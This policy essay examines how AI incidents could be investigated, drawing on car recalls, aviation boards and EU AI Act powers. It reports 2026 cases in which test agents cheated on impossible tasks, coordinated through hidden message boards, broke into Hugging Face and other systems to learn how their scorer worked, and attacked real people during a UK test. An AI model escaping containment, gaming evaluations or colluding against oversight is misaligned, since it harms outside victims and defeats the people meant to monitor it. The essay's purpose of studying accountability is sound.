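If a pattern looks suspicious, investigators open a preliminary evaluation and demand the manufacturer's records, including crash claims and design changes. They may then conduct an engineering analysis with their own tests. If they find a safety defect, the agency asks for a recall and can order one if the company refuses, though the company can fight the order in court. Most companies agree to a recall before the agency orders one. A manufacturer that itself determines that a safety defect exists must tell the agency within five working days.

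Even with all this data, NHTSA missed a deadly defect in General Motors (GM) cars. The ignition switch in some small models could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting engine power and disabling the airbags. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open, but colleagues saw no clear trend. GM engineers had known about the loose switch for years. In 2006 one of them approved a stronger version without changing its part number, which made it much harder for later investigators to see why newer cars had fewer failures. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and a compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

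### Automated vehicles and the Cruise case

Quarterly counts were too slow for self-driving cars, so in June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring companies to report serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The order covered crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system had been operating in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency relaxed the deadline to five days in 2025. Congress had already given NHTSA power to demand information about possible defects, so the order did not require a new law.

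Under the standing order, a company must report a crash based on facts it can establish quickly, such as a death, a hospital visit or an inflated airbag, even if it has not decided whether its software was at fault. The reports do not show how far the cars drove without crashing, so they are poor evidence of which driving system is safest, but investigators can use them to decide what to examine. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report every time a model got into a computer system without the system owner's permission, whether or not anyone was hurt and whatever the model was doing at the time.

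On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA and its follow-up ten days later both left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said its officials saw a video from Cruise that ended when the taxi first stopped, and learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. On October 24 the department suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers.

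Lawyers whom Cruise hired to review the affair blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find an intent to deceive. They found that staff had relied on playing the video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging themselves. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and separately a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Losing its permits did far more damage to Cruise than the fines, and GM stopped funding the taxi business that December.

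Cruise could not hide the dragging for long because doctors, police officers and the seriously injured woman could contradict its account. An AI developer faces fewer witnesses. If Heron copied files from another company's server, the victim might see strange traffic, but the instructions, the model's reasoning and its other attempts would be in the developer's records.

### What investigators would need

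Logs come first because they are the easiest evidence to lose. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and soon overwritten. The EU code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but much of the useful evidence is created before anyone knows an incident has occurred.

Storing the records of agents that work inside a company is cheap. If 1,000 agents each produced 20 megabytes of text a day, five years of records would take up about 36 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Customers' conversations are harder to keep, since privacy rules or contracts may require the company to delete them. A law could require a company to keep internal agents' records routinely, and to stop deleting other records as soon as an employee suspects an incident. The company could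 also give a regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, so that the regulator could detect any later change.

Investigators would also need the exact version of the model, with the instructions, tools and safeguards it had at the time of the incident. GM's unchanged part number shows how much trouble a small gap in version records can cause. If Heron's developer updates the model every week under the same name, an investigator who tests the current version may find nothing wrong.

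With the right version, investigators could rerun the event, but if Heron misbehaves once in 100 runs, they would need about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. They would also need a copy of the test environment, and sometimes records from another company. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes Anthropic's three summer incidents to a configuration error at Irregular, its testing partner, which gave Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. A subpoena power that covered only developers would not reach records held only by Irregular.

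Internal messages can show things the logs cannot, such as whether an engineer warned that a test environment was leaking and how a manager replied. But messages omit what people said aloud, and staff may delete them. Investigators therefore also need to be able to question employees without those employees fearing for their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI last autumn showed how hard that is to arrange.

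### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI voluntarily let METR conduct an inquiry. METR's staff and a contractor worked in the company's offices for six days, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Korbak and two other researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before.

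OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the events that led to the firings. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help read the logs.

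OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. They said the company generally keeps employment matters private.

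The researchers deny leaking anything. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally. It was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the industry was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the story.

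Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they received no written explanation. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the way the company talked about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). That effect does not depend on OpenAI's motives, since an employee who does not know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably avoid all such conversations.

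Korbak called the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also destroy the best evidence of whether anyone leaked, which is a problem for both sides. An investigator could require all contact to go through a channel that keeps a record the company cannot read. Written rules on what staff may share, which Korbak wants, would protect careful employees and make real leaks easier to prove.

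The law would probably not have helped the three much. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues, but METR is not among these recipients. The EU code similarly gives, as an example of a healthy culture, not retaliating against people who inform "competent authorities". Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup, Broadband Breakfast reported. Legislators who rely on private evaluators should extend the protection to staff who answer those evaluators' questions.

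### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and companies risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff, according to Fortune (2026). Direct conversations with engineers are valuable because companies can answer information requests through their lawyers.

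Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for as much access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the testers do, so the company cannot learn their questions.

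When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who are among the most experienced available.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

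The Commission also has sources other than the developers. Their staff can report violations through an anonymous tool. Businesses that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel, but they must give their names, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Companies that don't build on a model cannot use this channel even if the model attacks them, so it excludes the people most likely to notice a break-in.

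Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The technology news site TNW counted 36 people in the enforcement unit when the powers began, and Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38. The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos the agency received, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

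### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to the Reuters report *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, published in Asharq Al-Awsat. The Commission then sent each company two requests for information. According to KultureGeek, it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments, and it received the replies on November 24.

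Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though this could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about what happens when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

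Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's argument that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers reply that the Act covers only models already on sale. On the official's reading, a company's duties would be hard to plan for because they would depend on an accident it was trying to prevent. On the lawyers' reading, a developer could cause serious damage in Europe without breaking the Act if it had not yet started selling the model.

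The Commission has a narrower argument, because the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of the most capable models. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would let the Commission question how a company prepared the test without proving that the escape itself was illegal. The argument is strongest for a model already on sale in the EU. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's case involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so lawyers may have to argue about the two separately.

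The timing may also matter, because the duties began in August 2025 but the Commission did not gain the power to fine until weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies may well go to court whatever the Commission decides.

### Trying the rules on past incidents

A court ruling would settle what the EU exemption means, but not whether it is wise. Legislators can judge that by checking, for every known incident of 2026, which of the four reporting rules would have covered it and by what date officials would have been told. They should then run the same check on a simpler rule that requires a report whenever a model enters a system without permission. If the simpler rule would have covered many more serious incidents without producing thousands of trivial reports, it would be the better trigger.

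Regulators also need to know how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose developers reported 40 break-ins by their agents in a year, victims and security firms independently found 20, and 10 were on both lists. Developers would have reported half of the break-ins that others found, which suggests they reported about half of all break-ins. The total would then be about 80, including 30 on neither list. If both lists tended to miss the same well-hidden break-ins, the real total would be higher.

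A drill would show whether companies keep the evidence investigators would need. An official could pick an ordinary internal test from six months earlier and ask the developer to produce the logs and the exact model version, and to run the test again. A company that could not do this probably could not do it after a disaster either.

Regulators could use the anonymous staff surveys that the EU code lists as a sign of a healthy culture to find out whether employees feel free to talk. Every large developer could ask the same questions each year and publish the results. If employees at OpenAI reported feeling much less free to talk after October 2026, and those at other developers did not, that would support the researchers' claim that the firings had frightened their colleagues, whatever the reasons for the firings.

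## Should accident investigators be separate from the regulators who punish?

Employees' answers to an investigator depend partly on what the investigator can do with them. An official who can fine the company or pass the interview to a prosecutor will usually have to deal with a lawyer before speaking to the employee. Aviation has addressed this since the 1970s by assigning accident investigations to bodies that can't punish anyone and leaving penalties to regulators and courts. The AI Kill Switch Act would combine the two roles by letting the Department of Homeland Security question a developer's staff under oath and shut down the model they work on.

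### Why separate them

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash, but only their own airline had been warned. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme, then handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days normally avoids a penalty. NASA has received about two million reports.

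Denmark passed a law in 2001 that kept air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the country's air traffic control company. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be credited to the protection alone. Most of the reports also concerned mistakes that hurt nobody, and people have more to lose by talking after a fatal accident.

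A regulator that investigates accidents may also have to report its own failures, which is hard to do. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on signs of the danger in its own data.

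A prosecutor also has a different goal from an accident investigator: the prosecutor has to show that someone broke a rule, while the investigator tries to learn why a reasonable person did the wrong thing. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, said at the meeting on the Washington collision that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence".

### What victims are owed

An inquiry that spreads the causes of an accident over a whole system could end up excusing the managers who built that system. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that talk of models going rogue was a "convenient framing" for the company. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blamed the attack on OpenAI's neglect of basic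 engineering.

Victims such as Hugging Face may reasonably want compensation and a public finding of fault as well as an explanation. Penalties also give other developers a reason to spend money on containment before anything goes wrong.

These are good arguments for punishment, but they don't show that the investigator should impose it, since under separation somebody else does. Separation can duplicate work, because two teams may want the same records and witnesses, and it can deprive prosecutors of evidence if the law keeps interviews confidential. The NTSB's rules are one way to limit both problems.

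### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, then moved it out in a 1974 law. That law declared that no agency could do the job properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The president appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party.

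After a major accident, the board sends a "go team" of three to about a dozen specialists, who are on call and leave within hours. An investigator-in-charge leads the team. They secure the flight recorders and the wreckage, then divide into groups on subjects such as engines, weather and the crew's performance. The board can subpoena records and witnesses.

The board then invites outside organisations, called parties, to help. The FAA takes part by law. The others usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions, whose engineers and pilots join the specialist groups. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages. Parties need permission to publish what they learn. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, after a Boeing executive discussed the inquiry with reporters.

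This arrangement gives a small agency the knowledge of people who designed the aircraft, but also lets a manufacturer help establish the facts about its own product. A study by the research organisation RAND recommended that the board rely less on parties and more on independent investigators.

The groups write factual reports, which the board publishes. The board may also hold a public hearing. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis. The board's members vote on the "probable cause" at a public meeting, usually one to two years after the accident. The Washington inquiry took just under a year, which Homendy praised as exceptional.

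Finally, the board makes recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal. The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and counts about four in five as adopted. That is a high rate for nonbinding recommendations, but the figure is the board's own and gives a change in a training manual the same weight as a redesigned aircraft.

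A regulator's rejection of even one safety recommendation can be disastrous. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended making changes to the door compulsory, but the FAA's head instead accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to fix it. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Investigators still face political resistance. In February 2026 NTSB chair Homendy was still pressing Congress to act on the Washington collision and called a House bill "watered-down", according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths*.

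Congress has also forbidden anyone to use the board's reports in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about facts, but a jury may not hear the board's opinion of the cause. This rule makes it safer for companies to help investigators and discourages them from fighting over each sentence of the final report.

The FAA takes part in NTSB investigations and can act on what it learns. The FBI takes the lead if the attorney general concludes, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that someone may have caused the accident deliberately. A pilot who talks to the NTSB therefore still runs some risk of punishment. The NTSB gets access to evidence and witnesses through its subpoena power and the parties' interest in being present as much as through any promise of leniency.

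### Three other investigators

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which began work in 1998, copies the NTSB's design. Its best-known case, in which a separate regulator punished the company, was an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City that killed 15 workers in March 2005. Six months later the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, announced a fine of more than $21 million. The board investigated for two years and found that OSHA itself had done too few thorough inspections of refineries, which a fine against BP could not have shown. OSHA then began a national refinery inspection programme.

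The CSB has also had to go to court for evidence. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, resisted the board's subpoenas, and an appeals court ruled for the board only in 2014, four years after the disaster. The board's budget is about $14 million a year. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the board, which criticises regulators' work, on the ground that it duplicated that work.

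Among accident investigators, the Cyber Safety Review Board worked on the subject closest to AI. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government and technology companies. It had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated with its investigation of a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service, perhaps because the government was a large customer. In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the breach, which exposed the Commerce Secretary's messages, was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

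But the board never examined the SolarWinds hack, the first task Biden's order gave it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Congress had not created the board, so the department could end it without a congressional vote.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. The act says their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. Unlike the American cyber board, they will be able to enter premises, seize evidence and demand information. The government expects to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

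| Body | Can compel evidence | Can punish | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Yes | No | Congress |
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | No | Congress, or starve it of money |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | No | The executive, which did so in 2025 |
| British automated vehicle inspectors | Yes | No | Parliament; a minister appoints them |

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

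On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

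*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explained much of what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

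About 1,200 agents used this message board. They soon worked out how to generate the code that proved success, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Investigators seeking only to punish might never have asked why the agents attacked, but the answer is useful to other developers because it shows that impossible tasks in a test can push agents into attacking outsiders.

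The investigators had unusual access in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and let them question nine researchers. It invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete, and gave them roughly $400,000 of free computing.

OpenAI nevertheless set the limits of the investigation. It gave the three investigators six days on site and confined them to events between June 26 and July 13. They agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI said it had deactivated the model. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it removed some details of how that model had been trained.

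The investigators also had so much data that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself supplied about 5% of the attackers. They found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

In a footnote to their report, METR's investigators wrote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The argument for separation is that people speak freely to an investigator who can't punish them. But METR also couldn't investigate without an invitation, and that made its investigators careful about what they wrote. The NTSB doesn't have this worry because it doesn't need to be invited.

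Their seven questions also left out the decisions of OpenAI's staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and on-call staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided the test didn't need to stop. An accident investigator would ask what those staff had been told, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what they stood to lose by stopping it. Jackson and Ford (2026) noted in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that another team had seen agents using a message board in late May. Jackson and Ford also complained that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed that outside inquiries shouldn't depend on a company's permission.

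Other researchers later found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had left on an obscure German wiki since May. It also emerged that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, and no outsider had publicly assessed that break-in by early September, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. In a letter of September 9, Blumenthal (2026), the Democratic senator, asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. On the same day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions and accused the company of having "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Unlike a subpoena, a letter lets a company choose how fully to answer.

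### Investigations by the people involved

UK AISI faced the opposite problem after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during AISI's own July test. The institute had all the records but was investigating itself. The models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project, whose developer refused the code.

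UK AISI published its *Incident Report* within weeks, searched about 40,000 earlier test transcripts for similar behaviour and found that the incident had caused no real-world harm. It also promised real-time monitoring in future tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This was a good response, but an outside investigator would have pressed harder on why the test had run without such monitoring.

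Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a separate analysis by the model's developer, which appeared in October. The two organisations had different reasons to be defensive, and UK AISI could have blamed the model while Anthropic could have blamed the test. Anthropic did not excuse its model, and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Accounts from two interested parties are a better check than one, and the NTSB applies the same principle when it lets parties propose rival conclusions, but here nobody had authority over both organisations to settle a disagreement.

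In August UK AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The institute then replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. This weakens the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, though it doesn't show what the model believed in July. Crash investigators can rarely rerun an accident like this, and being able to do so is one of the best reasons to expect AI investigations to be productive.

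Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to examine the company's own four break-ins. The access lasted eight weeks, far longer than METR's six days at OpenAI, but Anthropic still chose the investigator.

An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The portal's records could show what the agent took, if the government had kept them for three months, but only OpenAI's records could show why it was there. An Australian investigator would first need to establish when OpenAI's staff learned of the breach. If they knew in June, OpenAI chose to delay telling the government, which might warrant punishment. If they found out only in September, OpenAI's monitoring had failed, and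 finding out how would do more good than a fine for late reporting.

### California's lawsuit

California has taken the punitive route. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers that fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16 California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.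 Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted that the Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers.

The state could obtain evidence through the suit that METR never saw, because it can demand internal messages and question under oath the people who let the test continue. But OpenAI's lawyers will prepare every answer, and engineers who might have explained a mistake to METR informally now have good reason to say as little as possible. If the case ends in a settlement, much of the evidence may never become public. California's lawyers may also be able to prove a violation of state law without finding out how training produced the behaviour.

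### A standing AI investigation board

Like LawAI, METR wants someone to investigate serious incidents. It proposes that companies log misbehaviour systematically and examine the worst cases, ideally through independent researchers who would look for the "motives" behind a model's conduct and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Tracking is a smaller job than finding causes, though it would help an investigator choose cases.

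*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the main alternative to separation. A single government agency would have the authority to study the model and relevant documents, and to make every relevant AI company improve its defences. The advantage is speed, because if Heron, the hypothetical model, escaped through a flaw that four other developers shared, the agency could order all five to fix it at once. The drawback is that the engineers who could best explain the flaw would be talking to the agency that might then restrict their product.

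Aviation gets much of the speed of a merged agency while keeping investigation and enforcement separate. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations long before its final report, and the FAA can ground a fleet within a day. This works because most of the NTSB's important recommendations go to a regulator that can make them compulsory. The US has no such regulator for AI, so an AI investigation board would send most of its recommendations to the companies it had just criticised, with only publicity to back them up. Creating a board therefore makes more sense alongside one of the regulatory bills than in place of them.

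The history of the other boards suggests a few choices for Congress. Congress should create the board by statute, so that a president can't end it as easily as one ended the cyber board. The board should have subpoena power over developers, their testing partners and their cloud providers, and it should sit outside CAISI, which may have tested the model before the failure. Developers could take part as parties, since nobody else understands their systems as well, but the board should hold its own copy of the evidence and choose its own tools for reading it, rather than depend on the developer's model.

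The NTSB's pace would be too slow for AI, because a report published 18 months after an attack would describe a model that the developer had already replaced, perhaps several times. An AI accident board could publish the facts and urgent recommendations within 60 days and take longer to determine causes. It could also adopt the NTSB's compromise on lawsuits, under which courts may see the facts but not the board's conclusions.

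Cost is a modest obstacle. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a technical employee at $350,000 a year, so 30 investigators would cost $10.5 million, less than the CSB's whole budget. If each serious inquiry took five people four months, they could complete 18 a year. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, so the board would have to leave minor cases to the companies. Finding 30 qualified people would be harder than paying them, because they would need to understand frontier models and be independent of the companies that build them.

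Blumenthal's letter noted that breaking into other firms could be a federal crime, and engineers who fear prosecution can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, whatever the board promises. Congress could bar prosecutors from using what people tell the board, as it has done for some other compelled testimony, while still letting them build a case from other evidence. Employees who falsified records or knowingly ignored an escape should not get this protection, because they could use it to avoid responsibility.

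### Testing whether separation helps

California's suit could help show whether investigators learn more through compulsion or voluntary cooperation. METR and OpenAI have both published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, based on voluntary cooperation. If the state's subpoenas and depositions reveal important facts that both left out, such as a manager who overruled a warning, legislators should put compulsory access first. If sworn testimony adds little, or if witnesses tell the state less than they told METR, that would support creating a body that can't punish. A judge could help by releasing as much of the record as possible without exposing trade secrets.

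An experiment could measure how much the threat of punishment discourages people from admitting mistakes. Developers already run security drills, and an organiser could have each participant make a small mistake during one, such as approving a test environment with an open internet connection. Participants would then be randomly assigned to an interviewer who reports to a regulator or to one who, by law, can't share names. If 60% admitted the mistake to the first and 80% to the second, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The threat would have to be real, so a regulator would need to agree in advance to act on what it heard. If the two groups were equally frank, Congress could save the cost of a second agency and give the regulator's own investigators more independence instead.

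## What limits should bind the power to inspect or stop a model?

Congress could give an accident board subpoena power and station inspectors inside AI companies, but the Constitution would limit how officials used these powers. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes. Companies also own their trade secrets and have a right to contest a fine. Congress could respect all these limits by writing the law carefully, but otherwise the law might fail in court just when officials needed it.

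### When an inspector needs a judge

In September 1975 a federal workplace inspector asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained, learned that nobody had, and refused to let him in without a warrant. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the inspector needed one. But it made the warrant easy to get, because the agency does not need to suspect a violation and can instead show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan.

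An AI regulator that inspected every developer above a spending threshold twice a year would have a neutral plan for choosing whom to inspect, but one that singled out a company the White House disliked would struggle to show that it had such a plan. Warrants suit inspections at a set place and date, so they fit less well when an embedded evaluator reads a company's internal messages all year.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In 1982 police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, as state law allowed, and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search in New York v. Burger (1987), reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business expects less privacy. Warrantless inspections of these businesses are allowed only if they are necessary, the government has a substantial interest in regulating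 the industry, and the law limits inspectors' discretion well enough to replace a warrant.

Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which governments have regulated for centuries. AI developers have been subject to a few state disclosure laws for less than a year. A detailed federal statute would strengthen the case for including AI, though a judge might object that Congress could then remove any industry's protection from warrantless inspection by regulating it.

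Patel also matters because it was about records, which AI inspectors will want most. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down, 5–4, because owners had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The Court said police could still issue a simple subpoena and guard the register while a judge considered the objection.

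A court could well apply the Fourth Amendment to the FRONTIER Act's private auditors, even though the amendment binds only the government. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of them and encouraged others. The Act's auditors would report to the government, and a developer that refused them access could be fined up to $1 million a day. The attorney general would have to sue to collect the fines, so a judge would eventually hear the developer's objection, but by then a month's refusal could have cost $30 million.

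Charlie Bullock of LawAI raised a similar concern about the bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026. In comments collected by thezvi, he praised its rules on auditors' access to information as better than the FRONTIER Act's, but called them "a little undercooked" and said they had Fourth Amendment problems. He gave no reasons there. The most likely problem is the one in Patel, since evaluators under Anthropic's bill would register with the Commerce Department and have to report imminent dangers to it. The more access a law compels, the more important it is that the company can object before complying.

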